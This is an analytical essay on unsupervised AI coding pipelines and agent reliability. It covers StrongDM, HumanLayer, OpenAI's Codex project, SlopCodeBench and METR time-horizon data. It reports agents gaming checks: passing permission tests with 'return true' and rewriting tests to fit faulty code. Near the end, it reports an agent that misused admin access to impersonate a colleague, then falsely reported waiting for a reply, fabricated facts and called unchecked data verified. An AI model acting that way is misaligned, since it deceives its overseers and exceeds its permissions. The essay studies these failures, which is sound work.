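The agents did not get far until the team added tests, and then they took shortcuts. Suppose a function should decide whether an employee may open a database. If the tests only try employees who have permission, the function can pass them all with one line, "return true", which lets everybody in. This is reward hacking, or satisfying a check without doing the work it was meant to measure. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its faulty code, because both were in the same codebase.

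The team responded with scenarios, each describing something a user does from start to finish, such as joining a company and getting access to the right systems. It often kept them outside the codebase so that the agents writing the code could not read them. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back some of their data to test a model on examples not used in its training.

An AI model judges each run of each scenario. The team uses "satisfaction" to mean the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. If 50 scenarios run 20 times each and the judge accepts 980 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 98%. This score suits software that itself contains an AI model and so behaves a little differently each time.

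However, a 98% score could mean that every scenario fails now and then, or that one of the 50 fails every time. If that one tests whether a stranger can get in, 98% is a terrible result, so a team also has to look at each scenario's results. The score also can't reflect a scenario that nobody wrote.

StrongDM's software works with outside services such as Slack and Okta, which manages employees' logins. Running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and trigger their defences against abuse, so the team had agents build working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The imitations also let the team test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

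Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Taylor checked the imitations with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that developers use to connect to the real service. This is a good check because the agents did not write the libraries, but an imitation could still differ from the real service in ways that no library depends on.

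McCarthy suggested that a team spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the small units of text AI companies charge for. Willison put that at about $20,000 a month and found the method far less interesting at that price.

### Where the StrongDM team went

The team released two of its products. Attractor, the factory's central coding agent, consists of three documents and no code. To use it, people give the documents to their own agent, which writes the program. CXDB, which stores agents' conversations and the output of their tools, is ordinary software with about 32,000 lines of code.

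McCarthy didn't publish how many faults reached users, so outsiders can't tell how well the factory worked. Trying the idea on software that manages permissions was bold, because a fault there can let an intruder in.

Delinea, a larger seller of access-control software, agreed to buy StrongDM three weeks before McCarthy's essay appeared (Delinea, 2026). It completed the purchase soon after the essay, on 5 March, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026).

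All three team members have since left. Taylor and Chauhan founded Software Dark Factories Inc., which helps other companies build such pipelines, according to Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026). McCarthy now runs Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to a speaker profile on Sched.

Their departure does not suggest that the factory failed, since founders often leave after a sale and all three have built their next companies around the same idea. But whoever maintains the factory's code at Delinea is working with software that its makers never read, and neither the buyer nor the founders seem to have published how well it has worked since.

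In June 2026 Taylor and Chauhan demonstrated the factory to Commoncog's members. Commoncog's writer, who doubted that anyone could produce good software at scale this way, felt as if "my idea of software engineering" were dying. The reaction shows how impressive the factory is to watch, but an hour's demonstration can't show how well its code will last.

### HumanLayer throws its code away

HumanLayer, a San Francisco company that makes tools for programming with agents, tried the same thing in the same month. Its chief executive, Dex Horthy, told a conference in June 2026, "We went full lights off." *Dex Horthy*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, calls the factory "lightly supervised". Both descriptions may be fair, because Horthy says elsewhere that for a time he read the agents' plans but not their code.

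For three or four months, the HumanLayer team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover from it, but they did not. The product grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four programs that passed messages to one another in several ways. In November and December 2025, the team archived the code and started again because repairing it would have been harder, Horthy says in Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*.

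Horthy (2026), in *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, describes how such a project goes wrong. The agent can't fix a fault, however carefully anyone words the request. Somebody then has to dig through code the team stopped reading three months earlier, while the site is down and the users are angry. The workers at Hamtramck were just as stuck when a welding machine broke down.

HumanLayer's abandoned product was about the same size as CXDB, so it did not fail simply because it was large. StrongDM had put a great deal of work into scenarios and imitation services, which may explain the difference. CXDB may also have problems that nobody has reported.

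### Is the fault in the training?

Horthy blames the way AI companies train coding models. They give a model a programming problem, let it try many times, and test each attempt. Then they adjust the model to make the successful attempts more likely. A typical problem is a bug from an open-source project that takes about 15 minutes to fix. An attempt scores one if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else, and zero otherwise.

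An ugly fix therefore gets the same score as a clean one. The damage appears months later, when changing one part of the program keeps breaking others, and by then it is very hard to trace to the original attempt. Agents also imitate the code they find, so each bad pattern makes the next one more likely.

Horthy's conclusion that no harness can solve the problem goes too far. He argues that reviewing agents have the same gap in their training, and that a model that could recognise good code would probably have written it in the first place. But a model may be better at judging code than at writing it, just as people often notice bad sentences in their own drafts that they missed while writing. A person can also write down what good code looks like and have an agent enforce it.

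Joe Ruscio, who interviewed Horthy for Heavybit, pointed out that HumanLayer had used the models of 2025, and that models improved sharply that November. Horthy predicted that even newer ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable, would produce "a ball of spaghetti" if they added five features a day for six weeks. HumanLayer has not repeated its experiment with them. Horthy also accepts that each new model can handle a larger program without anyone caring about the code.

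Ruscio then asked why the factory couldn't have an agent tidy the code after every fifth feature. Horthy said that models can do enormous clean-ups when someone tells them what is wrong, but that an open request to improve the code rarely produces anything worth keeping. When Fable came out, he asked it to reorganise 5,000 lines of interface code and named the patterns he wanted removed. It did roughly what he asked, but added other patterns that he thought made the code worse.

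HumanLayer sells a workspace in which people and agents settle the design of a program before an agent writes it. Fewer companies would need that workspace if dark factories worked well, so Horthy has a commercial reason to say that they fail. McCarthy, Taylor and Chauhan have a commercial reason to say that they work. Horthy's story has one advantage, because the discarded product was open source and outsiders could look at the code.

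Since the failure, people at HumanLayer have gone back to reading code. Before an agent starts, they approve what a feature should do, how it fits into the system and how the program is laid out. Small jobs still go straight to an agent. Horthy estimates that this process is two or three times as fast as working without one. We expected this return to a hybrid design from the factory record, but HumanLayer is only one company.

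### A million lines at OpenAI

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI began a new product and agreed not to type any of its code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the product had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes and grown to seven people. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes the product as an AI agent for analysing data, used by hundreds of OpenAI's staff.

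A million lines in 1,500 changes is about 670 lines per change. Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day for the team to review every change. Lopopolo writes that people could review changes but did not have to, while ZenML describes a rule against human review. Either way, other agents did most of the reviewing.

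The engineers worked on the harness instead. Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. Whenever it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it, much as a Toyota team looks for the cause of a fault after fixing the car. Several of these additions made a large difference:

- Codex could start a separate copy of the product for every change, click through it in a browser and read its logs. It could film a bug, fix it and film the result.
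- The team first put all its instructions into one huge file, which went out of date and left Codex less room for the task itself. A file of about 100 lines that told Codex where to look things up worked better.
- Every part of the program had to follow the same arrangement of layers, and code in one layer could use only certain others. Automatic checks enforced this, with error messages that told Codex how to put the mistake right.

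The code still got worse, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including poor ones. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but it could not keep this up as the amount of code grew.

The team then wrote down its preferences as rules, such as reusing shared code instead of writing another version of it. Background agents now regularly search for code that breaks the rules, grade each part of the program and propose small repairs. A person can check most of these repairs in under a minute.

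This is a good reply to Horthy's claim that no harness can help. The agents did not need their own sense of good design, because people had given them rules for it. But the rules cover only the kinds of decay that somebody has noticed and can describe. Lopopolo writes that the team does not yet know how coherent the design of such a program will remain over years.

Böckeler (2026), writing for the consultancy Thoughtworks, objects in *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI's measures keep the code orderly but do not verify that the product does what it should. This is a little unfair, since Codex did try out its changes in the running product, but Lopopolo gives no figures for how many faults reached users. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing AI can maintain code.

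The team also let changes through with few compulsory checks, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for a product whose users are mostly colleagues, but it would be a bad rule for the online shop, where some mistakes can't be undone.

### How far had other companies gone by late 2026?

Few well-known companies seem to have stopped reading code entirely. PostHog makes tools for studying how people use software. Its *Can software factories actually work?* reports that agents write about 70% of the company's changes and that people skim at least 80% of those. That leaves at most 14% of all changes that agents wrote and nobody looked at. PostHog places itself a little closer to full automation than Ramp, Cursor and Uber. Skimming is much less thorough than a proper review, so these figures may overstate how much of the code people understand.

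The games company Roblox is aiming for full autonomy. *Prompt to Prod* (Swerdlow, 2026) describes how the company confines its agents to secure environments and uses past code reviews to teach them what its engineers know.

Strands, Amazon's open-source project for building agents, has gone further in practice. Its factory works alone for hours at a time, reproducing and fixing reported bugs, reviewing changes and tidying the code on a schedule, according to *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026). The factory also built the version of the project's own harness written in the programming language Rust. Strands already supported other languages, so the agents probably had a working version to follow. Fujitsu's software factory also did its best work on conversions.

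The most detailed figures come from a much smaller company, the hiring marketplace Twill. Its software factory has two people and merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November, according to *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026). To review all of November's changes, each person would have had to read more than 15 a day, including weekends.

Urgent repairs to Twill's live site peaked at eight in August, seven of them for defects. There were four in November, only one of them for a defect, which is one urgent defect in 931 changes.

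However, the count leaves out faults that nobody had noticed, and probably also minor ones that could wait for the next routine change. Twill was also an unusually good place to try this. Cate (2026) explains in *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* that it was moving an existing business off a no-code platform, a service for building websites without programming. The old site showed what the new one had to do, and the team could design its checks from the start. Cate thinks adding such checks later is much harder, especially for medium-sized teams.

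Twill consistently spends more on running its automatic checks than on AI. This fits the prediction that effort would move from making things to checking them, although here machines do most of the checking.

### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

Companies choose which of their experiences to publish, and each changed several things at once, whereas a benchmark can give every agent the same job. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent must extend its earlier code to meet a new requirement. It has no memory of the earlier conversation, so it must work from the existing code.

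One problem asks for a program that searches other programs' source code, at first only in Python. Later checkpoints add two more languages, then searches for code structure instead of exact words, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rewrite much of it later. The agent never sees the researchers' tests, and the requirements describe only what the program should do, so it makes all the design decisions itself.

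The researchers ran 15 models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model completed a whole problem without a mistake.

This scoring is harsh because each checkpoint repeats the tests from all earlier ones, so a single mistake at the second checkpoint can cause every later one to fail. If we count only the tests for new requirements, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints, and if we count only the main behaviour the requirements describe, it passed 66.8%. Real teams would also let an agent run the old tests and correct its mistakes, which SlopCodeBench does not allow.

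Across all the models, the share of checkpoints where the main behaviour was correct fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Worsening code quality may explain some of this, but later requirements may also be harder in themselves.

### How to measure decay

The researchers measured the decay itself with a score called erosion. Programmers divide code into functions, small named pieces that each do one job. Agents tend to squeeze new features into functions that are already complicated, and erosion measures how far this has gone. Each function *f* gets a "mass":

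mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through the function, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. SLOC is its number of lines of source code. Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose that the address page in the online shop has three functions:

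| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the address | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Find the order | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Handle the request | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only the last function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72 ÷ 118, or 61%. The shop now also wants to let customers choose a delivery time. The agent could add this in two ways that would look the same to customers. If it adds the code to the last function, that function grows to 64 lines and a complexity of 20. Its mass becomes 20 × 8 = 160, and erosion rises to 160 ÷ 206, or 78%. If the agent writes a new function of 25 lines with a complexity of 8, that function has a mass of 40, and erosion falls to 72 ÷ 158, or 46%.

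Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function of a program written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven settings with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one small function and use it seven times. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5% of runs.

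### Do people write tidier code?

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source projects written in Python:

| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Agents' code was twice as eroded as people's. Human-written projects with fewer than 100 stars (users' marks of approval on the code-hosting site GitHub) scored about the same as the most popular ones, so the gap can't be explained by the researchers picking only famous, well-kept projects.

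Erosion also grew five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in people's projects, but this comparison is weaker because the steps were different. An agent's step was a whole new requirement in a small program, while a step for people was the gap between two randomly chosen changes in a project's history, and one change barely affects the average of a large project.

To get better code, the researchers gave three OpenAI models a list of bad habits to avoid and, in a separate test, told them to plan before writing. The list worked well at first. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average of 0.34. But the code still decayed about as fast from its better starting point. The only exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over time when it had the list.

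Tidier code did not work better, either. With the list, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of checkpoints, compared with 14.8% without it. Across the three models, this share fell by 2.4 percentage points with the list and by 3.6 with the plan. The two prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average.

These results are evidence against relying on instructions alone, but OpenAI's product team also used agents dedicated to cleanup and automatic checks that rejected bad code. SlopCodeBench has neither, so it measures how fast agents' code decays when nobody maintains it.

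### Newer models, similar scores

In August 2026 Horthy tried newer models on six of the 36 problems, with 30 checkpoints in total. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each passed every test at 10 of the 30 checkpoints. Two runs of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did so at 8 and 7. According to a summary by Tabbit, each configuration ran only once, and Horthy does not treat the result as statistically conclusive.

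It would be easy to conclude that models had doubled their score since GPT-5.5's 14.8%. But Snorkel AI, the company that helped to fund the benchmark, has published scores for newer models on all 196 checkpoints. I compare them here with the best model in the original test:

| Model | Every test | New requirements only | Main behaviour only | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
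| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed a third of the checkpoints in Horthy's run but only a seventh of the full set, with the same version of the harness. Either the six problems in Horthy's run were easier than average, or Sol's higher score was luck.

On the full set, the best strict score has risen by only three checkpoints. The newer models are better at the main behaviour, but they still break or miss something at five out of six checkpoints, and none has less erosion than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra did better on verbosity, scoring 0.158, about half of GPT-5.5's 0.32 and lower than the average for the human projects, assuming Snorkel AI still measures it the same way.

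A different test points to a similar weakness. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* include tasks that require an experienced engineer's taste as well as correct code. The best model, Opus 5.5, succeeded on 39.3% of them.

### Does untidy code matter if only agents read it?

Programmers keep code tidy mainly so that other people can understand and change it. If no person will ever read the code, perhaps only its behaviour matters. Lopopolo similarly holds that the code does not have to suit human taste, as long as it works and future agents can follow it.

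SlopCodeBench offers some support. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted the agent's results at the next. Erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed (−0.018) and a weak one with cost (0.167), accounting for less than 3% of the variation in cost. Program length predicted cost much better, with a correlation of 0.502, or about 25% of the variation. An agent has to read code before changing it, and a long program costs more to read whether or not it is tidy.

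But the longest problem in SlopCodeBench has only eight checkpoints, while HumanLayer's agents worked for months before the team gave up. An agent can probably cope with a messy program while it is small enough to read in full. In a large program, the agent reads only some of the files, so it is more likely to miss code that its change will break. The benchmark's problems are too short to show how much this matters.

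Untidy code would also matter less if it were easy to replace. Machine shops expect cutting tools to wear out and keep spares. A software team could likewise let its code decay and have agents rewrite the program from its specification every few months. Attractor already works a little like this, since every user's agent writes a new version. For a product with many customers, though, the specification and the scenarios would have to cover everything those customers rely on, even if it was never promised, because anything left out could change with each rewrite.

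Teams also cannot easily guarantee that only agents will ever read their code. HumanLayer assumed this until its agents hit a fault they could not fix. Better models will make such faults rarer, but a team that hits one will have more unread code to search.

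## Do errors pile up when an agent works unsupervised for a long time?

HumanLayer's agents worked for months before they hit a fault they could not fix. A long job can fail even when a worker gets nearly every step right, just as a row of 100 good machines can spend most of its time stopped. Manufacturers apply the same formula to yield, the share of units without a defect. If a line has N steps, each with yield p, and the steps fail independently of one another, then

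line yield = pᴺ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step production line makes about 90% of its units without defects, and a 69-step line makes slightly less than half. An agent can take hundreds of steps to build one feature, so a 1% error rate per step would ruin most features if mistakes couldn't be corrected.

Most mistakes are not final, because the agent or a test may notice them. Suppose that something catches a share d of the errors and fixes them at once. A step then goes wrong for good only if an error occurs and also slips through, so

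effective yield = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, the effective yield is 0.999, and the line can run for about 690 steps before its yield falls to one half. The table gives this halfway point for other values:

| Yield of each step | No errors caught | Half caught | 90% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 27 | 138 | 1,386 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 138 | 693 | 6,931 |
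| 0.999 | 693 | 1,386 | 6,931 | 69,314 |

Halving the share of errors that checks miss helps exactly as much as halving the number of errors the agent makes. An agent that errs on one step in 20 but catches 99% of its errors will run, on average, twice as long before one slips through as an agent that errs on one step in 1,000 and catches none. A team can therefore make its pipeline more reliable by improving its checks, without waiting for a better model.

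The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that a long job's early steps are as easy as a short job's, and that repairs come immediately. None of these assumptions fully holds for real agents.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

A coding agent's steps differ too much to share a single p, so researchers usually measure whole tasks. The best-known measurements come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and uses the time they take as the length of each task. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

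A time horizon measures task difficulty and is a poor guide to how long an agent can be left alone, because agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

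The pace of progress is better established than any single horizon. METR has few long tasks, and people rarely have time to attempt them. In January, METR's older set had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

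The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and today's models are already well past the easier range.

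A software pipeline does not fit neatly into this scheme. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. A pipeline might also ship a thousand one-hour changes, but they all go into the same program, and each has to work with the results of the earlier ones. Its reliability is probably somewhere between that of many short tasks and that of one extremely long task.

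### Four times out of five

Few businesses would ship code that works half the time. METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is much shorter than the 50% length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives both lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, quotes them for GPT-5. The last row shows METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

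| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The gap seems to be widening, but the last row is uncertain. After METR corrected a mistake in its method in early March, Cotra (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that interval, the ratio would be about 5, no larger than GPT-5's. If the models of November 2026 have a ratio between 4 and 14, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of between two and seven hours.

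An agent with a 50% success rate may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This matters a great deal for a pipeline that handles failure by trying again. If every task were a coin toss and a perfect check picked out the good attempts, at least one of five tries would succeed 97% of the time. If the tasks instead divided as GPT-5's did, and the mixed third were coin tosses, one try would still succeed 50% of the time, but five tries would raise that to only 66%, because the agent always fails at a third of the tasks. The camera retries in FANUC's factory had the same limit.

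Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six current models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. The commentator Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so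 the exact multiples mean little, but scoring alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly. If Tuesday's work is just as hard, its chance of getting both days right is 25%. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that agents fail in roughly this way. The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails in the next stretch of work, given that it has not failed so far. If this rate is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This is the same formula as for the factory, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

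A constant hazard rate has the great advantage of predicting how long a task an agent can do at any level of reliability:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2 minutes |

Each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that models would need about two more years for each extra nine, based on the seven-month doubling time METR had measured at that point. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, each nine would take about one year.

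People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the prediction is 25% at 3 hours, 6.25% at 6 and only 0.4% at 12. Ord mistakenly gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, and the correct figure strengthens his point. People may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, which would be a large advantage on long tasks. Or the data may combine skilled people with less skilled ones, in which case results on the long tasks would mainly reflect the skilled ones.

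The 80% horizons also cast doubt on the half-life model. If the hazard rate were constant, they would be about a third as long as the 50% horizons, but in METR's estimates they are a quarter as long or less. Another analyst, Hamilton, fitted a more flexible curve whose shape parameter is 1 when the hazard rate is constant and less than 1 when it falls. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind about agents in 2026, and Zhao (2026) quotes him in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* as saying, "Instead their hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on."

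A falling hazard rate would make long unattended runs much more attractive, because a team could watch the first hour and then safely leave the run until morning, like the machine operator in Leicester.

### Why success curves cannot settle the question

Zhao showed that the curves do not support this conclusion. Suppose that an agent does two kinds of task in equal numbers. On easy tasks it has a 99% chance of getting through each hour of work, and on hard tasks a 50% chance. The hazard rate never changes within either kind. Someone who plots the average success rate against length will still see it appear to fall:

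| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 25% | 61.5% | 17% |
| 3 hours | 97% | 12.5% | 54.8% | 11% |
| 10 hours | 90% | 0.1% | 45.3% | 1% |

An agent in the tenth hour of a hard task is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was at the start. But by ten hours the agent has already failed almost all the hard tasks, so the average success rate falls only as fast as success on the easy ones. A manager who saw only the last column might therefore wrongly conclude that agents become safer as they work.

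Ord had mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2025. Zhao turned it into a proof about the curve that METR fits:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls. Zhao proved that when β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce exactly this curve. A mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates can also produce it. If β is below 1, which means that the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, falling hazard rates fit as well. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these three explanations, because they all predict the same curve. A β above 1 points to a rising hazard rate under Zhao's model, but no value of β can rule one out.

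If an agent attempts each task several times, and always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty, and those differences can explain the shape of the curve. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in METR's data, all the runs of a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if each run were a fresh draw.

Zhao used these repeated runs to estimate the hazard rate within tasks. The main analyses showed no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data, the base estimate suggested a rising rate. But this result did not appear for any of the ten when Zhao used only the tasks whose length METR had measured with people, so it may come from errors in the estimated lengths.

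### The same steps in a longer task

All of these estimates treat the first hour of a four-hour task like a one-hour task. METR's data cannot be used to test this assumption because each task has only one length, so Zhao built tasks to test it.

Each task was a chain of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in the first list and then add the next entry in the second. If the chain starts at 3 and the first entries are 2 and 1, the next number is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. Zhao generated 100 chains of 48 steps and made a short version of each from its first 24 steps. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, tried each version eight times.

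When the task was 24 steps long, the model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs. When the task was 48 steps long, it got the first 24 right in only 573 of 800 runs, even though the sums in those steps were identical.

The factory formula would have greatly overestimated the agent's success here. An agent that succeeds at 24 steps 87% of the time should succeed at 48 steps about 76% of the time, since 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76. In the 48-step version, the agent got the first half right in only 72% of runs. It did much worse in the second half, and few runs finished without an error.

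Zhao repeated the comparison in three more experiments with new chains, two with the same model and one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy on the shared steps fell every time. Because 24 steps were too easy for gpt-oss-20b, Zhao compared 48 steps with 96, and accuracy on the first 48 fell by 31.5 percentage points.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists. They added only 144 tokens to Qwen's prompt, far fewer than in the long documents people usually blame for confusing a model. When Zhao gave Qwen the long lists but asked for only the first 24 answers, accuracy was still much lower than with short lists. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more answers seemed to matter too.

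Zhao also gave Qwen the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct number at step 24. Its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Dividing a long job into short ones can therefore prevent the extra errors, but only if each new job starts from a verified result.

These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, and a coding agent may behave differently. An agent that can rerun tests has chances to recover that Qwen lacked. But long programming tasks tend to involve more files and longer instructions, so the same effect could easily appear there. Until someone tests this, a team should not estimate the reliability of a week's work by multiplying together results from a day's work.

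### What happens inside a failed run

In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the office chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* to show how a failure develops. They then examine 95 other failed runs, from six multi-agent systems, to find where the fault entered, when it became visible, and whether anything could have warned the agents.

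The faults usually entered early. In the largest group of runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap before a fault became visible was 67% of the run. About 42% of the faults were bad decisions an agent made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a fact the agent had never looked up or a placeholder in place of a real access key.

Early faults don't necessarily show a falling hazard rate, because an agent that gets stuck also makes its run longer. The 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner make the original mistake fall earlier relative to the length of the run, whenever in the task it happened. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

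In 72% of the failed runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, and in 34 runs the agents responded, usually by trying again or making a new plan. No response fully removed the fault. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The agents then repeated the same loop with different actions, whereas jidoka would have made them look for the cause.

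### How much do 95 failures prove?

The finding that no response removed the fault follows almost automatically from how the researchers chose their cases. They studied only failed runs, and in each one they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. A fault that the agents had fully repaired would not have led to the failure, so the count would exclude it. Wang and colleagues mention runs in which the agents repaired a real error and then failed because of another one.

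We therefore can't estimate d, the share of errors that agents catch and fix, from this study. Even an agent that fixed 99 of every 100 mistakes would seem to fix none if we studied only the one it missed. The 88% probably also overstates how often agents ignore warnings, because runs in which an agent heeded the warning were more likely to succeed and drop out of the sample. The 72% is more useful because it shows that most of the failures agents missed came with evidence a better check could have used, whatever share of errors agents already catch.

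An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and no person has checked a sample of its records to see how often they would agree. In the largest group of runs, people had already marked the step that decided each failure. Claude's starting point for the fault was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases, which is somewhat reassuring. The runs come from collections published in 2025 and mostly show agents answering questions. Current models may notice more of the evidence than the agents in these runs did.

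A text search, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, showed that 26 of 58 runs by one system had crashed when the AI provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. People had blamed one of the other agents for 21 of these failures, but the fault was in the software around the agents. A team that measures only its model's reliability would miss this kind of failure, just as a factory that tests only its robots would miss a faulty conveyor.

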